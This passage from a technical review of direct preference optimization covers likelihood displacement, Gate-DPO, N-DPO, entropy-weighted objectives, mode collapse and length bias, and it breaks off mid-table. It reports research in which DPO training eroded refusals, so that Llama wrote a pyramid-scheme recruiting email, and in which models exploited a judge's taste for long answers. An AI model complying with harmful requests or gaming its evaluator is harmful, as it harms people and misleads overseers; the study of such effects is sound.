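In one version, s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, and τ is 0.10. The weight w is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.08 at s = 0.05. In the other version, τ is 0.005 and s is the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, which makes the method sensitive to a few very improbable tokens. Here w never falls below 0.44, so the push always keeps almost half its strength. Training treats w as a constant, so the model cannot lower the loss by changing w.

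The gate reduces the harm that entangled gradients do to the preferred response, which now gains probability if w · (g⁺·g⁻) is below ‖g⁺‖². In the earlier example, that requires w < 2/3. The separate coefficients β⁺ and β⁻ in *3D-Properties* work the same way, but they apply equally to every pair, while w varies between pairs and over time.

The gate also makes training on a pair fade later. Suppose the rejected response has lost 50 nats and the preferred one has not changed. At β = 0.1, DPO's push on the preferred response is 0.0007, while Gate-DPO's with w = 0.1 is 0.038, 56 times as strong. The same β therefore allows much more training under Gate-DPO than under DPO.

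Mouiche and Bahi trained four models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters on two datasets, always at β = 0.1. With gating, the average log-probability of preferred responses rose in all eight combinations. The largest difference from DPO was for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on UltraFeedback, where the average fell by 7.3 nats with DPO and rose by 11.8 with gating. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on dialogue data, the average fell by only 0.06 nats with DPO, so gating had little to correct. Additional supervised training before DPO did not help Pythia on that data, which agrees with Pang and colleagues' result.

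Cal-DPO, another method in the comparison, adds squared terms that pull a⁺ toward 1/(2β) and a⁻ toward −1/(2β), or 5 and −5 nats at β = 0.1. These terms set targets for each response's level as well as the gap between them. On the Pythia model, Cal-DPO alone raised the log-probability of preferred responses by 1.0, nearly as much as gating did.

The size of these benefits is uncertain. The main results give a change of −11.9 for preferred responses under DPO on the dialogue data, but the sensitivity tests give −4.8 for what should be the same setup. Gating reversed the decline in both. The evidence on text quality is weaker still. The gated models won 52 to 69% of comparisons, but each comparison used only 30 prompts, and the judge picked the answer closer in meaning to a reference, not the better-written one. The small models often fell into loops with either method. When asked to describe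 the sea, both models looped, and the DPO model repeated "flat" more than 50 times.

### N-DPO and the outlier tokens

N-DPO, from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, keeps the two responses' combined likelihood near its starting value. Let p be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The method adds

λ · (log[(p⁺ + p⁻)/(p⁺_ref + p⁻_ref)])²

to a length-normalized DPO loss. If both responses start at p = 0.4 and both fall to 0.2, the squared logarithm is 0.48. If the preferred response rises to 0.5 and the rejected one falls to 0.3, the sum does not change and the penalty is zero. The loss can thus separate the responses without lowering both.

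The paper's motivation is that probability taken from both responses must go to responses that nobody has judged. But p is an average over tokens, not the probability of a response, and a 200-token response with p = 0.4 has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁰. Holding the sum of two such averages constant therefore barely limits how the model distributes the rest of its probability.

N-DPO had higher chat scores than DPO on all three models. Its average benchmark scores were also higher, by 1.8 points for Mistral, 2.3 for OLMo and 6.3 for Llama. Only part of these gains comes from the added term, because N-DPO also normalizes for length. Setting λ to zero while keeping the normalization lowered the chat score by only 0.7 to 1.9 points.

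The paper also measured how the fall in likelihood was distributed over tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell the most in each response typically lost about 10. In Mistral, 4.9% of tokens fell by an average of 4.1 nats, while the average fall over all tokens was 0.30. In OLMo, 1.8% fell by an average of 5.9 nats, compared with 0.16 overall. By a rough estimate from these figures, these few tokens account for about two thirds of the net decline in both Mistral and OLMo.

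Many of the outliers are ordinary tokens, such as full stops, line breaks, "the" and fragments of words. In OLMo, the end-of-text token was the second most frequent outlier, after the line break. This helps explain why quality can improve while whole responses become much less likely. A model that is more likely to start a new paragraph where the preferred response had a comma loses several nats at that position without writing worse text. Losses on the end-of-text token are an exception because they are linked to looping.

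N-DPO made the largest falls much smaller in Llama, but the average fall per token rose from 0.30 to 0.48 nats in Mistral and from 0.16 to 0.38 in OLMo. The settings may explain the difference, because the researchers tuned each method separately. N-DPO used about three times DPO's learning rate in all three models. It reduced displacement only in Llama, the one model where its β was higher, and so stricter, than DPO's. After conversion to standard DPO's scale for 182-token responses, N-DPO's β in Llama was about 0.016, compared with 0.01 for DPO. It was about 0.005 in Mistral and 0.016 in OLMo, compared with 0.03 for DPO in both.

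### The same terms under a demanding loss

Li and colleagues tested three of these terms in the setting where their models collapsed, training Llama-2-7B on the driving lists for 1,512 steps with the per-token ranking loss. Without any added term, 74% of the probability removed from the model's former choices went to a single token.

Their remedy acts on the common-mode offset b, the average shift in the final hidden states. It hides b from the rejected side of the loss, as in the intervention described earlier, and adds one or both of two penalties. One is proportional to the length of b. The other is proportional to

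κ · log Σ exp(W_v·b/κ), summed over all tokens v,

where W_v is a token's unembedding. This is a smooth version of the largest amount by which b raises any token's logit. The length penalty keeps the offset short, while the logit penalty lets it grow in directions that do not favor particular tokens. The run in the last row of the table used the logit penalty.

| Added to the ranking loss | Withdrawn probability on one token | Degenerate samples | Pairs ranked correctly |
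|---|---|---|---|
| SFT term | 71% | 2% | 97% |
| N-DPO term | 78% | 18% | 96% |
| DPO-Positive term | 81% | 24% | 96% |
| SFT term and offset control | 20% | 6–12% | 95% |

None of the likelihood terms reduced the concentration of probability much. With offset control, the largest share went to an ordinary token instead of a rare one. Offset control also kept the share at or below 15% in Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, again with little loss in ranking accuracy.

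The run with only the SFT term, however, produced the healthiest text. Li and colleagues found that the SFT term can move the vocabulary well to positions after the end of the desired answer, where the term no longer constrains the model. A user who reads only the answer would not notice the damage, but it could still appear if the model continued past its usual stopping point.

Their results on UltraFeedback separate the two kinds of remedy more clearly. The win rates again come from the reward model Skywork.

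| Training on UltraFeedback | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ranking loss alone | 25% |
| With offset control | 17% |
| With the SFT term | 64% |
| With both | 65% |
| Standard DPO | 66–68% |

Here the SFT term restored text quality, and offset control without it did not. Reducing the SFT weight from 1 to 0.1 in the combined method lowered the win rate to 52%. Preventing a single token from taking over and keeping the text good are separate problems, so a method can solve only one of them.

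Offset control also has limits. At six times the base budget, with only the SFT term, more than 80% of the withdrawn probability went to one token in OLMo-3. Penalizing the offset's length and its effect on the logits prevented this, but about half of the withdrawn probability then went to punctuation and premature end-of-text tokens. A further penalty on the position-specific part of the shift solved the problem in OLMo-3, but in OLMo-2 the probability moved to families of related words.

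The test used a loss about as permissive as standard DPO with β = 0.0007, so it does not show that likelihood terms fail at ordinary settings, where standard DPO does not form a well even without them. The test also did not include Gate-DPO, which directly weakens the push against rejected responses and might behave differently.

### Why one likely response is not enough

A likelihood (SFT) term is computed only on the preferred response, where it raises the probability of each token given the preferred tokens before it. If the preferred response begins with "The" and the rejected one with "It", the term never evaluates what the model would write after "It". The preference loss lowers the probability of the rejected tokens that follow "It", but neither term determines which tokens replace them. When the model generates text, it soon reaches contexts that appear in neither response.

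A long response also starts with so little probability, as in the N-DPO example, that holding it fixed still lets nearly all the model's probability shift among other responses. An SFT term protects other text only as far as the network generalizes from the preferred response. The network evidently generalized well in Pang and colleagues' experiments, since accuracy rose on new problems.

Li and colleagues' measurements show that a network can limit the fall in a particular response's likelihood while a harmful offset remains. In their main driving run, the log-likelihood of preferred responses fell by only 21 nats per token, about a third of the drop the offset alone would have caused, because the position-specific part of the change compensated for much of it. A term that rewards high likelihood on preferred text can strengthen this compensation without removing the offset, which still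 affects the model elsewhere.

Mouiche and Bahi's measurements show the same pattern on a smaller scale. With Cal-DPO, preferred responses gained 1.0 nat while unrelated text lost 3.0. With the percentile version of Gate-DPO, the changes were +1.3 and −3.9. Some of that loss may be harmless, though, because the unrelated text includes randomly shuffled words. A forward-KL penalty on samples from the reference model, like the one Fisch and colleagues tested, would cover many more contexts than a single preferred response.

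### What published recipes can show

Published training recipes are a different kind of evidence, since they show settings that someone considered good enough to use. The table gives β on the scale of standard DPO. For losses that average over tokens, the conversion again assumes 182-token responses.

| Recipe | Loss | β as published | β on DPO's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | DPO | 0.1 | 0.1 |
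| Pang and colleagues | DPO with SFT term, α = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tülu 3 | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 0.027 |
| SimPO for Llama-3-8B | SimPO, γ = 1 | 2 | 0.011 |
| *When Data is the Algorithm*, one of eight models | Length-normalized DPO | 0.5 | 0.003 |

The published values differ by a factor of 50. The converted values differ by a factor of about 36 and rank in a different order. The conversion also depends on the assumed response length. For 1,000-token responses, Tülu 3's setting would correspond to a β of 0.005 in standard DPO, while Zephyr's would still be 0.1.

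The lowest converted β falls between two values that ruined other models in the sweeps described earlier, 0.005 for Tulu 2 and 0.002 for Olmo 3. That a β this low can appear in a published recipe is evidence against a universal safe threshold. The cause of the different outcomes is unclear because the recipes also differ in starting model, data, learning rate, number of steps and the form of the loss.

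A published β is informative only together with the learning rate and the length of training. Xie and colleagues saw repetition in DPO models only at higher learning rates. Li and colleagues found that, with SimPO's published settings for Llama-3-8B, tripling the number of training steps turned an improvement into a decline.

Another problem is that published runs are selected for performing well. Pang and colleagues chose the number of training steps by accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* chose its settings by AlpacaEval 1 scores. This is sensible practice, but developers seldom publish the runs that collapsed, so a collection of recipes cannot show how often a given β fails or how close a successful run came to failing.

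The same paper points out that developers have used direct preference methods successfully in models such as Llama 3 and OLMo, despite reports of displacement. That success doesn't show whether β, an added term, the data or early stopping kept the damage small. Isolating the effect of one means changing it while holding the others fixed, as Pang and colleagues did for the SFT term when they trained on the same GSM8K pairs with and without it.

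## Entropy terms and the loss of diversity

A likelihood term can keep the preferred response probable, but it does not directly keep a model's answers varied. To preserve this variety, researchers have adjusted the training objective to control entropy.

### Two penalties with one coefficient

The KL penalty, as noted earlier, already contains an entropy term. In symbols,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref),

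where H(π) is the trained model's entropy and H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y) is its cross-entropy with the reference model. The cross-entropy is high when the trained model writes text that is unlikely under the reference.

In the three-response example, going from the reference to the optimum at β = 0.1 lowers the entropy from 1.03 to 0.09 nats and raises the cross-entropy from 1.03 to 1.59. Lost entropy therefore accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.5 nats of KL. Because β controls both terms, raising it to restore entropy also pulls the model back toward the reference's most likely response, which is only second best.

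*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several KL coefficients, using reinforcement learning in which a program checks each solution and assigns the reward. Higher coefficients preserved more diversity but lowered pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

### Separate weights for entropy and closeness

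Two groups have proposed weighting the parts separately, for nearly opposite reasons. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, mainly wanted less entropy than DPO gives, while Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, wanted more. Their objectives are the same apart from notation. If T is the entropy weight divided by the cross-entropy weight, both maximize

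J(π) = E[r(y)] + Tβ · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref).

Setting T = 1 gives the usual objective. The optimum is

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp(r(y)/(Tβ)),

which is the usual optimum π* with every probability raised to the power 1/T and rescaled to sum to one. T thus acts as a temperature on whole responses: values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. The table applies this to the three-response example.

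| β | T | Probabilities | Expected reward | Entropy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33, 0.49, 0.18 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.983, 0.017, 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.59 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.879, 0.114, 0.007 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.49, 0.32, 0.19 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 1.24 |

The first and last rows have the same entropy weight (Tβ = 1) and almost the same entropy. But in the row with the lower β, the best response is the most likely, and the expected reward is higher.

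The derivation of DPO carries over. Write G for the trained model's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and G_ref for the reference's gap. The loss is

L = −log σ(β · (T · G − G_ref)),

which reduces to DPO at T = 1 because Δ = G − G_ref. Like the DPO loss, it uses only the responses in the dataset, so it never measures the model's entropy and leaves unseen responses just as unconstrained.

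The same loss can be written as −log σ(Tβ · (G − G_ref/T)), which is DPO with its coefficient multiplied by T and the reference's gap divided by T. Raising T makes the push on each pair fade at a smaller margin, as raising β does, but it also changes which pairs the model learns from. Before training, G equals G_ref, so the number inside σ is (T − 1) · β · G_ref instead of zero, as in DPO. With β = 0.1, T = 2 and a reference gap of 50 nats, a pair starts with a weight of 0.007 if the reference favors the preferred response and 0.993 if it favors the rejected one. DPO starts both pairs at 0.5.

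If a fraction p of annotators choose the preferred response, the optimal gap is

G = (1/T) · [G_ref + (1/β) · log(p/(1 − p))].

When labels are unanimous, this is infinite for every T, just as it is for every β in DPO. An entropy weight then affects the result only by changing how training proceeds.

### Majorities, minorities and the matching regularizer

The formula implies that training can strongly amplify a majority when preferences are mixed. Slocum and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, but 80% of people prefer the first. At β = 0.1, the KL-regularized optimum raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, so the model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. Even a 55% preference between two synonyms becomes 88%. With T = 2, the odds for the 80% majority's choice are still 1,024 to 1, and they don't return to 4 to 1 until T =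 10.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe another cause of the same outcome, which they call preference collapse. They assume a perfect reward model and β = 1, so training does not exaggerate the preferences. The reference model can still distort them, because the optimum multiplies the reference probabilities by the exponentiated rewards. If 70% of people prefer y₁ to y₂ but the reference model produces y₂ 99 times as often, the trained model produces y₁ in only 2.3% of the cases where it produces either one. Replacing KL with another f-divergence does not remove this bias.

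To check whether such imbalances occur, they sampled two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under the reference model. One response was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length explain this, since each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a factor below 1. A long response can be improbable even when the opinion it expresses is common, because many other strings express the same opinion. The large imbalances they measured between strings therefore may not reflect imbalances between viewpoints.

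Their remedy starts from the desired result, a model with probabilities proportional to exp(r), and works back to the penalty that produces it. Suppose a regularizer R(π) is added to each response's reward. At the optimum, the derivative of π · (r + R(π)) must be the same for every response. Substituting r = log π + constant gives

d(π · R(π))/dπ = −log π + constant,

and integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

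The terms with C₁ and C₂ add only constants to the objective, leaving the average of −log π, which is the entropy. The matching regularizer is therefore an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 and no reference model.

This failed in language models. A 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Perplexity is higher when a model gives its own tokens lower probabilities. The number of possible responses helps explain the failure. A nonsense string whose reward is 10 below that of a good answer gets only e⁻¹⁰ times that answer's probability, but a million such strings together are 45 times as likely as the good answer. The cross-entropy term normally suppresses such strings because they are extremely unlikely under the reference model.

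Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only where the reference probability is above a threshold, and keep the KL penalty elsewhere. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and a threshold of 0.3, this reduced the mismatch between the model's and the reward model's preferences over pairs of responses from 2.23 to 1.57. But the generated text became less varied, with its entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79, and its average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens.

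These experiments used reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. The argument applies to DPO only because the two methods have the same optimum when the fitted rewards are finite. It cannot be used to predict how far a DPO run will move toward that optimum.

### Objectives that specify a narrow target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, generalize the criticism, again for reward-based reinforcement learning. They compare any two responses at the optimum:

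π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the probability ratio between two responses by about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, as they are for two correct answers to a math problem, the factor is 1 and the ratio stays the same as under the reference. A correct method that is 100 times rarer than another under the reference therefore stays 100 times rarer, whatever β is. A separate entropy weight would reduce that ratio to 100^(1/T), or 1.6 at T = 10.

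Forward KL, despite its reputation for covering every mode, does not guarantee a diverse optimum either. With a forward-KL penalty, the best policy has the form

π(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example, this gives (0.875, 0.096, 0.029) at β = 0.1, which is more diverse than the reverse-KL optimum. At β = 0.001, though, the best response has 99.9% of the probability. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the choice of divergence. They argue that researchers have largely overlooked alternatives to reverse KL as a way to stop models from getting worse when they can make several attempts.

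GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards. Their method raises the reward of good responses that are rare under the reference, until the target gives all good responses the same probability. For two equally good responses, the rarer one needs a bonus of β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities, or 0.0046 for a ratio of 100 at β = 0.001. They report more diversity without lower quality in language models and in models that design molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides the reward by the outcome's current probability. The KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and only determines how close the model stays to the reference. Standard DPO has no explicit rewards to adjust in these ways.

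*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the opposite conclusion as a theorem, that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. The two conclusions rest on different definitions of collapse. The proof shows that the optimum gives some probability to every response the reference can produce. This is true, but the optimum can still put nearly all of its probability on very few responses. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the third response keeps a positive probability but would appear about once in 15,000 samples.

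### Concentration from the objective and from training

A trained model rarely matches its objective's optimum, so a narrow model does not by itself show that the objective is at fault. The split of collision probability, C, in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, separates the objective's contribution from that of training. For a trained model π̂ and a target p,

C(π̂) − C(p) = [C(π*) − C(p)] + [C(π̂) − C(π*)].

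The first bracket is the contribution from the objective, and the second is the contribution from training. Suppose the target for the three-response example is proportional to exp(r), or about (0.51, 0.31, 0.19), with a collision probability of 0.39. The optimum at β = 0.1 has a collision probability of 0.97, so the first bracket is +0.58. If training stops early at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the collision probability is 0.46 and the second bracket is −0.51. The model is then almost as diverse as the target only because it is far from the optimum, and longer training would make it less diverse.

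The paper's experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, where the optimum is the target and the first bracket is zero. Before fine-tuning on survey answers, three of four models had median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human respondents. With enough data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started more varied than the human solutions and others less varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups toward the human level. The paper proves that the gap in collision probability is at most √KL(p ‖ π̂), so a model that imitates its target well must also match its diversity. Preference training does not minimize this KL, so more preference data may not close the gap.

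Earlier findings reviewed in the paper suggest that the preference stage may not cause all of the loss of diversity. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced diversity in summarization but made no meaningful difference to it in instruction following. Karouzos and colleagues found that some model families lost the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. Annotators also tend to prefer conventional wording even among equally correct responses, so a reward that accurately reflects their preferences can favor typical text.

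### When less entropy helps

Preference training is meant to narrow a model's outputs somewhat. If annotators disagree because they make mistakes, a model that matches the proportions of their preferences reproduces those mistakes, while one that amplifies the majority preference corrects many of them. Slocum and colleagues suggest this may be why quality fell at high entropy weights. Xiao and colleagues likewise want proportional answers only for questions without a single correct answer.

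Omura and colleagues argue that reverse KL sometimes preserves too much variety. They fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of two overlapping ones. Minimizing reverse KL gave a wide curve that covered both peaks and the valley between them, while setting T = 0.6 gave a narrow curve on one peak. A language model with the wide fit might produce text that is unlikely under the reference.

They then trained a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback at β = 0.01, with three runs per setting. The table shows entropy adjusted for response length and percentage scores on math (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and instruction following (IFEval).

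| T | Entropy | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 |
| 0.95 | 1.22 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 |
| 1 (DPO) | 1.32 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 |

Entropy rose to 1.48 at T = 1.1 and 1.72 at T = 1.2, so T controls diversity as intended. Accuracy gains were small. In a second test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, T = 0.9 and 0.95 lowered the coding score from 2.7% to below 1%.

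The researchers also tested whether a slightly lower β would have the same effect as T = 0.9. DPO at β = 0.009 scored 25.1, 26.4, 31.9 and 59.5 on the four tests, lower than T = 0.9 on all of them. However, the two losses are nearly identical. Both multiply the trained model's gap by 0.009, but the T = 0.9 loss multiplies the reference's gap by 0.01, while DPO multiplies it by 0.009. For a reference gap of 100 nats, this changes a pair's starting weight from 0.5 to 0.525 or 0.475, depending on the gap's sign. The differences in score are 1.4 to 2.3 times their combined standard errors, so chance may explain part of them.

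### Entropy weight against sampling temperature

A developer can also change diversity after training by adjusting the sampling temperature t, which divides the model's logits at each token. For one-token answers, sampling from the DPO optimum at temperature t gives exactly the target distribution of training with T = t, but for longer answers the two distributions differ because sampling temperature rescales each token choice separately.

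Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it continues in one way 75% of the time and in another 25% of the time, while "B" has only one continuation. The three complete responses have probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40. Applying T = 2 to whole responses changes these to 0.40, 0.23 and 0.37, which keeps their order. Applying a sampling temperature of 2 to each token changes them to 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, so the response starting with "B" becomes the most likely. Small errors also accumulate over a long answer. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a nonsense token from 0.01% to 0.5% per position, the chance of at least one in 200 tokens rises from 2% to 63%.

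Slocum and colleagues compared the two approaches in chat by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on dialogue data at β = 0.1, with T between 1 and 11. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. Training with a higher T gave a better trade-off than raising the sampling temperature in all nine comparisons. When asked for stories about a doctor, the DPO model often reused the same name and family relationship. A sampling temperature of 1.4 added variety but also many non-words. Training with T = 2 also added variety, with much less damage to the text.

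The experiment did not include DPO at higher β. Raising T to 2 doubles the coefficient on the trained model's gap, as does using β = 0.2 in DPO. Part of the benefit could therefore come from training that stops at smaller margins rather than from separating entropy from cross-entropy.

In mathematics the advantage was smaller and depended on the problem. The next table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one attempt was correct. The first three result columns are for the same DPO model at different sampling temperatures, and the last two are for models trained with a higher T and sampled normally.

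| Problems | Attempts | DPO, t = 1 | DPO, t = 1.1 | DPO, t = 1.2 | T = 1.1 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 21.7 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 21.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 63.9 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| MATH, medium | 128 | 69.1 | 62.7 | 46.9 | 62.0 | 67.0 |

Diversity helped on hard problems when the model made many attempts, since repeating a failed approach wastes samples. Ordinary DPO was best on medium problems. On hard GSM8K problems, the best T was 1.1, which beat the best sampling temperature by 4.3 points. On hard MATH problems, the best T was 1.2, and the lead was 1.3 points. These leads are modest, given that each figure is based on at most 200 problems.

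Omura and colleagues found a related trade-off. For most numbers of attempts, their DPO model solved the most GSM8K problems at a sampling temperature of 0.5. Training with T = 0.8 and sampling at a temperature near 1 did better than lowering the DPO model's sampling temperature. On coding problems, which usually have many valid solutions, T = 1.1 did better beyond 100 attempts.

Better sampling rules narrow the gap further. Min-p sampling discards tokens much less likely than the most likely one, which removes most of the nonsense high temperatures introduce. In the chat comparison, training with a higher T still beat min-p and two similar rules in six of the nine plots. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p to both approaches on the hard math problems, DPO did best on GSM8K and the model with the higher entropy weight did best on MATH.

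## Which behaviors end up reinforced

Entropy measures how varied a model's responses are, and KL measures how far they have moved from the reference. Neither shows whether the model now refuses dangerous requests, pads its answers or flatters the user. Researchers have measured several such changes after preference training, but only some studies varied β. The others can show that a behavior changed, but not whether stronger regularization would have prevented it.

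### Refusals that turned into compliance

Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. For each of about 370 training prompts, the model wrote two responses, and a second model judged whether each was a refusal. If only one was a refusal, the researchers labeled it as the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose the preferred response.

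Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. In one of Llama's pairs, both responses refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training Llama wrote it. One epoch of DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts. The data did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

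The researchers attribute the drop in refusal rates to likelihood displacement, in which training on a pair of two refusals moves probability from both of them to compliant responses. Training only on these pairs, or only on pairs of two compliant responses, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset.

They compared three remedies. The first added an SFT term to the loss. The second replaced the models' own responses with human-labeled responses from other models, always pairing a refusal with a compliant response. The third kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of preferred responses, in nats.

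| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59 | −48 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20 | +29 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labeled responses | +55 | +25 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −46 | −28 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering worked even though the preferred responses still lost a great deal of probability. Most of the pairs it removed contained two responses of the same kind. The remaining pairs more often contrasted refusing with complying, the distinction the training was meant to teach.

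The filtered runs may have done less damage partly because they were shorter. They used five percent of the data, about 18 pairs, which is less than one batch of 32, while an epoch on the full dataset takes about 12 updates. Shorter training cannot explain why refusal rates rose, but a random sample of 18 pairs would have been a useful control. The runs on human-labeled responses are also harder to compare because they used a learning rate five times lower than the others.

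β was 0.1 in every DPO run. A higher β might have limited the damage by making the push on each pair fade at a smaller margin. The researchers also chose the largest learning rate that still lowered the loss, 5 × 10⁻⁶ on the original data, which favors large changes. IPO, with a high target margin of 50 nats, lowered the preferred responses even further, by 73 nats in Gemma and 66 in Llama.

### Longer answers

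Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and summarization data at β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Lower values of β led to longer answers. Preferred responses in these datasets are only 5% and 8% longer on average than rejected ones, but the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

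To counter this, the researchers subtract α for every token from the reward in the RLHF objective. The derivation of DPO then gives

L = −log σ(βΔ + α · (n⁺ − n⁻)),

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose α = 0.01. If the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, the pair starts with a weight of 0.27, and if it is 100 tokens shorter, 0.73. Standard DPO starts both at 0.5. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which length could explain the preference.

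When the optimum is finite, each additional token multiplies a response's probability by exp(−α/β). For 100 extra tokens, this makes the response about 22,000 times less likely at β = 0.1 but only 7 times less likely at β = 0.5, so the same α penalizes length much more when β is low. With unanimous labels, the optimal margin is still infinite, and the length term matters only through the weights during training.

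Length-regularized models trained at lower values of β wrote answers as short, on average, as those of standard DPO models at β = 0.5. Yet their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. Their KL from the reference was also higher. Raising β shortens answers, but it also holds back improvements unrelated to length.

Length may also explain why DPO sometimes stops improving early. On the dialogue data at β = 0.1, answers became almost twice as long within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate peaked at that point. With the length term, the win rate rose steadily for two epochs. The final model won more often than the standard one, with less than 40% of its KL and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that standard DPO quickly exploits the judge's preference for long answers and then fails to learn subtler features.

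*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the optimization itself is sensitive to length. Its remedy, which changes how the loss computes a response's likelihood, made answers 10 to 40% shorter and improved performance.

#### Does a tight KL budget make a model rely on length?

Park and colleagues also measured how well length predicts the implicit reward. For responses in the dataset, the correlation was weak or absent. For text the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30 to 46% of the variance. Rafailov and colleagues extended this analysis in 2024 by fitting a regression to each checkpoint of their summarization models:

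log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = γ · (length of y) + error.

Length explained more of the variance in smaller models and, at every model size, under tighter KL budgets. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a lower β produces longer answers, because the regression measures the share of the variation that length explains, not how long the answers are. A model that has barely moved from its reference can have short answers even if length accounts for most of the small change.

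The researchers hypothesize that a model with limited capacity, because it is small or its KL budget is tight, relies on simple features such as length. Alternatively, the correlation may be partly arithmetic. On text the model itself writes, the average log-ratio is the reverse KL, and each token's average contribution to it is zero or positive. Longer samples therefore tend to have higher log-ratios even if the model learned nothing about length from training. Responses from the dataset do not have this property, which could explain part of the contrast Park and colleagues found.

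If only the arithmetic of summing over tokens mattered, length would explain more of the variance in the total as the KL budget grows, but Rafailov and colleagues found that it explains less. Suppose that each token contributes c nats on average, independently of the others, with a variance of about 2c, which holds when the model has changed only slightly. If lengths have a mean of 38 tokens and a standard deviation of 14, as the preferred summaries do, length explains 11% of the variance at c = 0.05 and 34% at c = 0.2. The arithmetic could still contribute to the result for model size, since the smallest model moved furthest from its reference.

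The order of learning may also explain why length's share falls as KL rises. Checkpoints with a low KL often come from early in training, and in the dialogue runs, length changed first. If other features come later, length's share will fall whether or not capacity is limited. Comparing early and late checkpoints at the same KL would help separate these explanations, as would measuring other simple features.

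Models also overoptimize things other than length, since the length penalty in the same study did not remove the decline at high KL. The length-regularized model had higher length-adjusted win rates, but it did worse than standard DPO at low KL.

### Skills outside the preference data

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* tested whether preference training damages skills that its data do not cover. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and another on math problems. They then trained each model for one epoch on dialogue preferences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

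| Test | After fine-tuning | DPO | IPO | MPO |
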